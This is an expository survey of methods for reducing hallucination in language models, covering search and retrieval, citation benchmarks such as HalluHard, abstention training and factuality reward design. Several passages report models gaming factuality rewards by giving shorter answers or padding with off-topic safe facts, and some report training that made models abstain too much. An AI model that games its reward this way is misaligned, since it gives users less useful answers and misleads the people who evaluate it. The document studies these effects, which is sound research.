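*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to run its own searches. The model can write a query at any point in its chain of thought. Software then pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the results, and the model continues with another query or an answer. The reward depends on whether the final answer is right, so the model has to learn by trial and error when a search helps. The training ignores the inserted text when it adjusts the weights, because the model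 would otherwise learn to write search results itself. Commercial assistants with web search also let the model choose whether to search and what to look for.

This flexibility means that a model may wrongly judge that it doesn't need to search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models without search on questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that real items leave faint traces in the training data, which encourage a guess. If so, a model may also skip a search when it has some knowledge of a topic but not enough to answer correctly.

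### Newer facts and checkable sources

Retrieval can supply facts that did not exist when the model was trained. More training can also add newer facts, but these start to go out of date once the training ends, whereas an operator can update a retrieval index at any time. Lewis and colleagues tested index updates with two copies of Wikipedia, from 2016 and 2018, and questions about 82 political offices that had changed hands in between. Their system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index, with no change to its weights. When the index and the leaders were from different years, it scored 12% or less, which suggests that it was mostly reading the names from the retrieved passages.

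Retrieval can also give the reader a source to check. A model without retrieval can still give a citation, but it has to generate the citation from its weights and may get the title or author wrong. A system that has fetched a page can link to it. The link only helps if the page supports the claim, and readers may not have time to check. In a study by Fan and colleagues, checking about 120 claims from ten replies to research questions took two postgraduate students around ten hours, because they first had to understand the papers.

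### How HalluHard tests citations

Short factual questions no longer reveal much about systems with search. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reaches 95.1%, and about 3% of the dataset is faulty, so little room for improvement remains. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search also helps on a broader test from Google, but notes that Google's own model ranks first.

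HalluHard is a more difficult test. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, so that the tested models would probably have seen the papers in training. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations, and the other half have between 5 and 30. The medical questions draw on guidelines such as those of NICE, which issues treatment guidance in England.

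Each test is a conversation in which the model answers an opening question and two follow-ups. A second language model plays the user and bases each follow-up on what the first model has written. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

A judging program then checks the citations. It extracts individual claims from each reply, along with the source cited for each. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of web searches and downloads web pages and PDFs, which it can read in full. It passes the most relevant text, about 1,500 words, to GPT-5-mini, which decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. For example, one reply cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the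 citation was correct, but SimpleQA excludes such questions.

Reading the whole source makes the judge more reliable. An earlier checking program, SAFE, uses only the short extracts that a search engine displays, so it can miss evidence deep in a document. SAFE agreed with the two students' joint verdicts on whether a source supports a claim 81.8% of the time, while the new judge agreed with them 87.9% of the time. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time before settling on a joint verdict. All these figures come from the same ten replies, so they are rough, and differences of a few points between models are weak evidence.

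Programming needs a different method, because code seldom has citations. The judge checks the whole reply for nonexistent packages, imports of missing functions, and calls to invented functions or options. One such error makes the entire reply count as a hallucination.

### Results with and without search

Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5, among the strongest models at the start of 2026, with and without web search. The table shows the percentage of claims (for programming, replies) that failed a check.

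| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking | with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5, a drop of 30 points, and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Larger models also had lower averages, but the difference was smaller. Without search, the average was 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, and 60.0% for Opus 4.5, its largest. In the GPT-5 family, the full model's average was 13 points lower than the nano version's.

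Most of the benefit from search came in research and medicine, where the models had to cite specific documents and failed about four times out of five without it. In law, search made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 Thinking, and more reasoning helped more than search did. Its hallucination rate in law was 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting without search, compared with 35.6% at the default setting with search. However, more reasoning did not always lower the rate, which was 28.8% at the low setting and 33.5% at the medium one.

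These rates measure how well a model supports its claims, not how often it is wrong. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the cited page does not contain it. The test is especially hard for a model without search, which has to produce its citations from memory, so search probably helps more here than it would in a test of truth alone. The judge also extracts only claims that come with a source, so a model can avoid some failures by leaving doubtful claims uncited.

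In the three fields with citations, the hallucination rate rose from one reply to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply came up again later in the conversation, because the model's input includes its own earlier replies and it can repeat their mistakes. The rate fell over the course of programming conversations, which tended to move from a broad request to a narrow one, such as fixing a single function.

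### The errors that remain

Search greatly reduces invented sources. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. It does much less to ensure that a real source supports the claim. With search, about 46% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims and 23% of Opus 4.5's still cited a real paper that did not support them. These estimates come from subtracting the share of claims with faulty references from the share of all hallucinated claims.

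A claim can lack support because the model misread the page or because it never read the relevant part. HalluHard counts both as the same failure, but Fan and colleagues give a reason to think the second is common. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. A model may therefore see a title and a summary, cite the paper, and fill in the details from its parametric knowledge. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often than GPT-5.2 did, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, so the gap between them may partly reflect how easy their sources were to read. Better tools for opening documents could fix this part of the problem without changing the models.

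A system can also find the wrong page and report it accurately. The page may be out of date, concern a different country or contain a mistake. HalluHard deliberately leaves these errors out because the cited page does support the claim. They still matter to users, such as someone following outdated medical advice, so the total share of unreliable claims must be higher than the table suggests.

### Legal research tools

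Finding the wrong document is a particular danger in law, where a court can overrule a decision that thousands of older documents still cite. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, studied this by testing commercial research tools in 2024 that search databases of cases and statutes. Some of the tools' makers had advertised them as free of hallucinated citations.

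The team tested the tools on 202 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so on about 33%, and GPT-4 without retrieval on about 43%. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately and completely, while Ask Practical Law AI did so for only about 20% because it often declined to answer or answered incompletely.

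Legal research tools that use retrieval still make mistakes. In an answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real and relevant case, so a search based on similarity will tend to find it, but the text of the decision doesn't show that it was later overruled. In another test, Ask Practical Law AI was asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage, and it did not point out that she had joined the majority.

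HalluHard is more recent and took 200 of its 250 legal questions from the Stanford study. With web search, 33.0% of Opus 4.5's legal claims and 35.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's failed the check. These figures can't be used to judge whether the commercial tools have improved, because HalluHard tests general models that search the open web, adds follow-up questions, and scores single claims, whereas the Stanford study scored whole answers. They do suggest that newer models with general web search still don't produce dependable legal citations.

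### Why added passages can discourage abstention

When a search finds nothing useful, a model should usually search again or abstain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what models do in practice. It defines retrieved text as sufficient if a reader could work out a plausible answer from it. Judging sufficiency does not require knowing the correct answer, so a system can do it for new questions as well as test questions. With suitable instructions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency about 93% of the time.

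The label helps separate two causes of error. If the model gives a wrong answer from sufficient text, it has misread the text. If the text was insufficient, the search failed, and the model answered when it probably should have abstained. The larger models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually answered correctly from sufficient text but often gave a wrong answer when it was insufficient. Smaller models such as Google's Gemma made many errors even with sufficient text.

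Adding passages also made models abstain less often. Gemma answered 10.2% of the questions wrongly without any passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of related text makes a model more confident. A poor search can therefore be worse than no search, because a model that would have abstained instead gives a wrong answer that appears to have a source.

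Models sometimes answer correctly even when the retrieved text is insufficient, because the passages supply part of the answer and the model's weights supply the rest. A rule that blocked every answer based on insufficient text would block these correct answers too. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model that combines the sufficiency label with the language model's own confidence and withholds the answer when the combined score is too low. This raised the share of correct answers by up to 10% for the same number of questions answered.

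### Training a model to abstain when its passages fall short

A developer can also train the language model itself to make this decision. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models that answer from retrieved passages. It builds on TruthRL, an earlier method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that these fixed rewards are too crude, because a confident error is worse than a hesitant one and an abstention deserves a reward only if the model would probably have been wrong.

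The model writes several replies to each question. With the default settings, their rewards are:

- For an answer: 2y − 1 − 0.5(c − y)²
- For an abstention: 0.5(2q − 1)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence, the average probability it gave to the tokens of its reply. A wrong answer scores about −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 and −1.08 at 0.4. A right answer's score rises with confidence, to a maximum of 1.

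The value q estimates how likely it is that the model's chance of answering this question correctly is below 50%. The calculation starts by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates using the other replies to the same question. With C right and W wrong answers, the result is a Beta(1 + C, 1 + W) distribution, and q is the share of that distribution below 50%. An abstention earns 0.44 points if one answer was right and five were wrong (q is about 94%), and −0.44 if five were right and one was wrong (q is about 6%). It always earns more than a wrong answer and never more than a right one. The training algorithm then makes replies more probable if they scored above the average for their question.

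Zhang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and gave them the same five Wikipedia passages for each question under every method. They report precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, and "truthfulness", which counts both right answers and abstentions. Both measures can rise just because a model answers fewer questions, so the table shows accuracy, error rate and abstention rate, calculated from their results and averaged over three sets of questions. "Right answers only" means training that rewards a right answer and gives nothing for an error or an abstention.

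| Model | Method | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Instructions only | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| | Right answers only | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| | TruthRL | 42% | 20% | 37% |
| | CalibraRL | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instructions only | 39% | 35% | 25% |
| | Right answers only | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| | TruthRL | 38% | 23% | 39% |
| | CalibraRL | 40% | 19% | 41% |

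Compared with TruthRL, CalibraRL lowered Qwen's error rate by about four points and slightly raised its accuracy. With Llama, it lowered both the error rate and accuracy by about six points, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. CalibraRL did better than instructions alone on both measures with both models, and it cut Llama's error rate by more than half.

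Comparison with the models trained only for right answers shows roughly how many right answers CalibraRL loses by abstaining. Those models answered nearly every question and got 15 to 18 percentage points more of them right, but their error rates were also 26 to 32 points higher. Only a little over a third of the extra answers were therefore right. The reward sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right, so most of CalibraRL's additional abstentions seem justified by that standard.

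Neither part of the reward was essential, since the average error rate rose by less than two points when Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty for misplaced confidence or replaced the adjustable abstention reward with zero. Training also reduced the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy by about 31%, but the gap remained large. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, it was still about 34 percentage points for both models.

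The experiment does not show that CalibraRL removes the effect that Joren and colleagues found. Every model received passages for every question, so we cannot compare how the same model behaves with and without them, and the results do not separate sufficient passages from insufficient ones. The learned caution also depends on the training questions. On HotpotQA, Llama gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones after training on TriviaQA, but five points more right answers than wrong ones after training on HotpotQA itself.

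## Training on preferences for checked facts

Retrieval supplies facts while a model is answering, so every question may need a search. A developer can instead use outside documents during training to identify which of the model's own answers contain fewer errors, and make answers like those more likely. The finished model writes without looking anything up. This training greatly lowers the share of false claims in long answers, but if the score used to rate answers is carelessly designed, the model also learns to say less or to go off topic.

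### From checked claims to pairs of answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, developed the method for biographies and medical answers. It has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt, such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft", at temperature 1 so that they differ.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims, as in FActScore.
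3. A small fact-checking model compares each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article. The answer's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.
4. Software pairs up the answers to each prompt and marks the one with the higher score as preferred and the other as rejected.
5. Training makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

Nobody has to label anything by hand. Ten answers about each person give up to 45 preference pairs, so the 296 people in the biography training set yielded up to 13,320.

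Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no documents. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a language model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one, so 16 identical answers out of 20 would give 0.8. The score is useful only if the model is calibrated, so that its answers vary more when they are less likely to be correct.

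### Direct preference optimisation

Older methods for learning from preferences first train a separate reward model to predict which answer a rater would choose, and then use reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs directly. It minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

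- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to the same answer.
- β sets how strongly the loss holds the model to the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to satisfy it.
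- σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The formula comes from two assumptions. The first is that a rater prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the answers' rewards. The second is that training should maximise the average reward minus β · log(π/π_ref), a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For the model that does this best, an answer's reward equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the constant and leaves the loss above.

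At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss does not depend on how far apart the factual scores are, so a pair that scored 90% and 40% has the same effect as one that scored 90% and 89%.

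### The first results

The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer for Llama 2 7B, tested on prompts about 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training set.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medicine: correct | Medicine: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all the sampled answers | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
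| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own assistant | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, pairs scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, pairs scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

The model trained with Wikipedia scoring had a share of incorrect facts 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's in biographies and 40% lower in medicine. Tian and colleagues also paid people to check answers from the older Llama 1. Human-rated accuracy rose by 26 points for biographies, about as much as the automatic score. In medicine it rose by 18 points while the automatic score rose by 27, so the automatic score probably overstated the gain. GPT-4 also judged the trained Llama 1 less conversational than the fine-tuned version in 31 of 40 comparisons.

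### Scoring well by saying less

Suppose one answer makes ten claims, eight of them true, and another makes three claims, all true. The first scores 80% and the second 100%, so the method above marks the second as preferred, although the first gives the reader five more true claims. A model trained on many such pairs can raise its score by leaving out lower-confidence claims.

The Wikipedia-scored model in the table avoided this problem and stated more correct facts than the fine-tuned version. The problem occurred in a stricter experiment in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if every sentence in an answer had support and 0 otherwise. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 51%, but the average number of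 claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6, and coverage of the points a good answer needed fell from 36% to 16%.

A model can also keep its answers long by filling them with safe facts about something else. Researchers at Meta asked a model in training who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

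### Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance

That example comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They first found that reasoning models made more unsupported claims than similar models without reasoning. Across six sets of prompts for long answers, 45% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, compared with 55% of DeepSeek-V3's. They suspect that reinforcement learning on maths and code neglects factual accuracy.

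The team set out to train Llama 3.1 8B to reason about facts before answering. The model first learned from the best of ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 prompts. The team then trained one version with DPO on 3,700 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair differed in length by at most 10%, so that an answer could not be preferred for being much shorter. Another version was trained with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, in which the model keeps writing new answers as it changes. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and GRPO made an answer more probable if its reward was above the average of the four.

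Online training needs a fast checker. The team used VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them against Google results, and cut its time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. The reward for a correctly formatted answer is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · w

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and w is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count.

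In the example above, the first term gives 8/11 = 0.73 for the longer answer and 3/4 = 0.75 for the shorter one, so adding 1 to the denominator removes most of the shorter answer's lead. With λ at 0.1, the detail term raises the scores to 0.95 and 0.89, and the longer answer wins. With λ at 0.01, the shorter one still wins narrowly. The relevance term can also change which answer wins. If μ is 0.1 and the judge prefers the longer answer to the original model's but not the shorter one, the longer answer wins by 0.83 to 0.75 without the detail term.

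| Training | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Best sampled answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Best answers, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Online, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
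| Online, all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Online, all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

DPO and online training reached almost the same precision, but the DPO model had a much lower win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers in this experiment, but it made them less relevant. Rewarding precision and detail produced the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims, but also the lowest win rate, because the model added true but general statements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded precision and relevance in their main model and set λ to 0, so the relevance term is the main safeguard for answer quality.

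DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (84 times as many as the trained Llama model), gave about as many supported claims per answer (30.7), but with a precision of only 55%. The comparison somewhat favours the Llama model because its training reward and the final test both used VeriScore, although in different implementations. The team did no human checking, and it measured helpfulness but not skills such as maths or coding.

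### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested those skills in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 0 if any part of an answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. Before training, the team searched Google for each prompt and stored up to ten web pages. During training, software picked the most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compared them with the whole answer in one pass. This was two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately. A false claim can go unpenalized if none of the stored pages mentions it.

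The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. The first column is the share of claims in long answers that lacked support. AlpacaEval tests general answer quality, and the last column is the average score on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval | Ten-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
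| Best sampled answers | 60.9% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Online, general quality judge | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Online, binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward cut unsupported claims by 39% with almost no loss of answer quality. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was wrong. Maths and coding scores held steady or rose slightly. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, unsupported claims fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, and the average score across the ten tests fell by half a point. The team stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of these tests, which may partly explain why the scores held up.

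The comparison in which VeriScore did poorly on AlpacaEval appears to use the VeriScore percentage without a relevance term. Meta's model also lost quality when the team removed that term, so VeriScore's poor result is not necessarily evidence against Meta's full reward.

The binary reward does not by itself prevent short answers. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with three claims then earns the reward 73% of the time and one with ten claims only 35% of the time, whereas a percentage score would average 90% for both. A penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, similar to the one behind DPO, keeps answers from becoming too short. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened this penalty, the model earned rewards with brief, uninformative answers, and tripling it restored the detail. The advantage of the binary reward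 is that the model gains nothing from padding, because adding an easy true statement raises a percentage score but can never turn a 0 into a 1.

### Checklists of what an answer should contain

Counting supported claims gives a trivial fact as much credit as the one the user wanted. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash draft a checklist of required and optional points for each question. An answer scores up to 0.8 for covering the required points. If it covers all of them, it can score up to another 0.2 for the optional points. The main reward weights having no unsupported sentences at 50%, the checklist score at 40% and beating the original model's answer at 10%.

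In the Llama-based model whose answers had shrunk under the strict reward, this mixture raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 38% and coverage from 36% to 46%. The gains were smaller in Qwen3-4B, where full support rose from 21% to 27% and coverage from 46% to 50%. With the checklist alone, coverage rose further, but the share of fully supported answers fell to 15% in the first model and 10% in the second. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of Meta's reward that kept terms for detail and relevance but used an all-or-nothing test of support. Coverage in the Llama-based model fell to 22%, so general reward terms for detail do not always prevent short answers.

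Two other methods add terms to a checklist reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual checklist, prepared before training, with a score for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) requires each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct, to keep models from exploiting the checklist.

### Feedback on single words

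All these rewards give one score to a whole answer, even though most of it may be correct. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, measured this on financial questions that Qwen3-8B had to answer from supplied documents. On average, only 2.8% of the tokens were hallucinated, but 95% of the groups of eight answers included at least one with a hallucination. Penalizing a whole answer for a few wrong tokens also makes its correct tokens less likely.

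BALTO marks the tokens responsible for each error. If the figure is wrong in a claim that revenue "declined by 11.4%", BALTO penalizes only "11.4%". Each wrong token gets −1, and the tokens of supported claims split a positive total of the same size evenly. With 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets 3/60 = 0.05, so the sum is zero. An answer without errors gets no adjustment, which removes the incentive to add safe facts. Across three tests and two Qwen3 models, models trained with BALTO scored on average 3.1 points higher on faithfulness to the documents than those trained with the best competing method, and 2.7 points higher on a combined measure of faithfulness and informativeness.

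Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California went further and did not train the model to write answers at all. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, they took summaries with deliberately inserted errors and trained a model to classify each token as correct or corrupted, adjusting a small set of added weights inside it. They then discarded the classifier, kept the adjusted weights and let the model write as usual. Training the model to recognise errors made it produce fewer of them.

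On 11 sets of documents unlike the training data, Qwen3-8B's summaries scored 87.1 out of 100 for factual consistency with this method and 84.7 with DPO. A version that classified whole summaries scored 84.3, so the more detailed labels seem to help. The method also came first with Gemma 3 4B, but not with Llama 3.1 8B. Shorter summaries do not explain the gains, since Gemma's were longer than before training. However, training on random labels also improved Qwen, so part of its gain may have little to do with learning what is true. Random labels made the results substantially worse for Llama and Gemma. The tests for both token-level methods check whether a given text supports the output, so they provide little evidence about facts recalled from memory.

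### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers written by experts can backfire, though it may seem simpler. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed why in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong.

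The team then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy on the test questions had dropped. A simple formula described the results well:

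test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on test facts that the model had known very well fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Removing the unknown facts from mixed training sets prevented most of the loss of accuracy. The best training material was facts the model got right only some of the time, rather than facts it knew perfectly.

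The study tested one model on short answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, though Gekhman worked on both studies. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set rose to 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts. The effect was 7.4 points when the team fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and replies.

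The two studies explain it differently. Gekhman and colleagues found that new facts about one kind of relation also harmed answers about others, and concluded that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model about invented places in real countries, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. After a million new facts, the model's score on real places fell by up to 39 points with realistic names, but by at most 4 with random codes. A general habit of guessing should have appeared with both. Instead, the new facts seem to overwrite stored facts about things with similar names.

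This explanation suggests a remedy. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and added a penalty whenever the model's token probabilities moved away from the copy's. With the penalty, performance on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention weights also protected the known facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

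Preference training largely avoids the problem because the model itself writes both answers in a pair. These answers mostly contain claims the model could already make, whereas an expert's answer may contain many it could not.

### New knowledge, or better use of old knowledge

Evidence suggests that factuality training mainly changes which stored facts a model states. Tian and colleagues tested their model on people who did not appear in the training set. The training could not have taught the model facts about these people, yet the model stated more correct facts than before. Their confidence-based version used no reference documents and still cut errors in Llama 2's biographies by 60% compared with the fine-tuned model.

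Training with the binary reward made Qwen3-8B more selective about what it answered without noticeably changing its knowledge. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the model answer every short question, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. On difficult science questions, it was 48.2% before and 48.8% after.

Other kinds of reinforcement learning may help a model reach facts that it has stored but cannot readily recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that leading models fail to recall 26% to 34% of the tested facts when they answer directly, but only 11% to 12% when they can reason first. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to recall a stored fact. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on rare facts helped models recall common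 facts of other kinds that the training did not include. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) studies whether reinforcement learning improves recall when models must answer immediately, so written reasoning cannot account for an improvement.

Better recall cannot supply a fact that the model never stored. In Meta's experiment, a larger share of the trained Llama model's claims had support than DeepSeek-V3's, but Llama gave fewer supported claims per biography (14.8 against 24.0). Wang and colleagues found that almost all the biographies their small models wrote from memory contained at least one unsupported sentence, whichever reward they used. They attribute this to how little the models knew about the people, and expect that improvement would take either more knowledge in the weights, retrieval, or training designed for that task.

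## Training models to abstain and to state their confidence

Preference training on checked facts mostly changes which claims a model includes in a long answer, but a short question gives the model less choice about what to include. If a model has not learned when a minor politician was born, it can only guess or abstain, and ordinary training favours guessing. Developers can instead reward abstention or train the model to state a confidence level that a user or program can act on. Both approaches have sharply reduced wrong answers in small models, though they have usually reduced right answers somewhat too. Badly chosen rewards have made some models answer every question and others abstain every time.

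### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Early methods used ordinary fine-tuning. In R-Tuning, published in 2024, a developer has the model answer a set of training questions and replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong. Fine-tuning on the edited data teaches the model to answer the questions it knows and abstain on the rest. The labels depend on what that model knows, so the developer has to make new ones for every new model.

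Meta built a similar test of knowledge into the training of Llama 3. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Software takes a passage from the pretraining text, and Llama 3 writes a factual question about it.
2. Llama 3 answers the question several times.
3. Llama 3 then acts as a judge, checking each answer against the passage and rating how informative it is.
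4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training target for that question.

The passage comes from the pretraining text, so the model has already seen the fact, and repeated wrong answers suggest that the model did not retain it. Training on a refusal also avoids the problem that Gekhman and colleagues found with fine-tuning on correct answers that are new to the model.

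Training on fixed labels can make a model too cautious or not cautious enough. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with a strict version of R-Tuning, which drew 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. After this training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 79% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 23% to 10%. Llama 3.1 8B, given retrieved passages, abstained on only 11% of questions and answered 49% wrongly. One weakness of the labels is that if the model gets a question right even once in 256 tries, the target remains the ordinary answer, so the training encourages the model to answer a question it would nearly always get wrong.

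### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Reinforcement learning needs no fixed labels because it scores whatever the model writes during training. It can teach abstention only if abstaining sometimes scores higher than guessing, which never happens when only correct answers earn points.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained models with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and then gave them maths problems that lacked the information needed for a solution. The training could reduce the models' refusal rate on such problems by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training set, with "I don't know" as the right answer, restored much of the models' tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. Unanswerable problems are the easier case for a developer because the right response is the same for every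 model, whereas whether a model should abstain when asked for an obscure person's birthday depends on what that model has stored.

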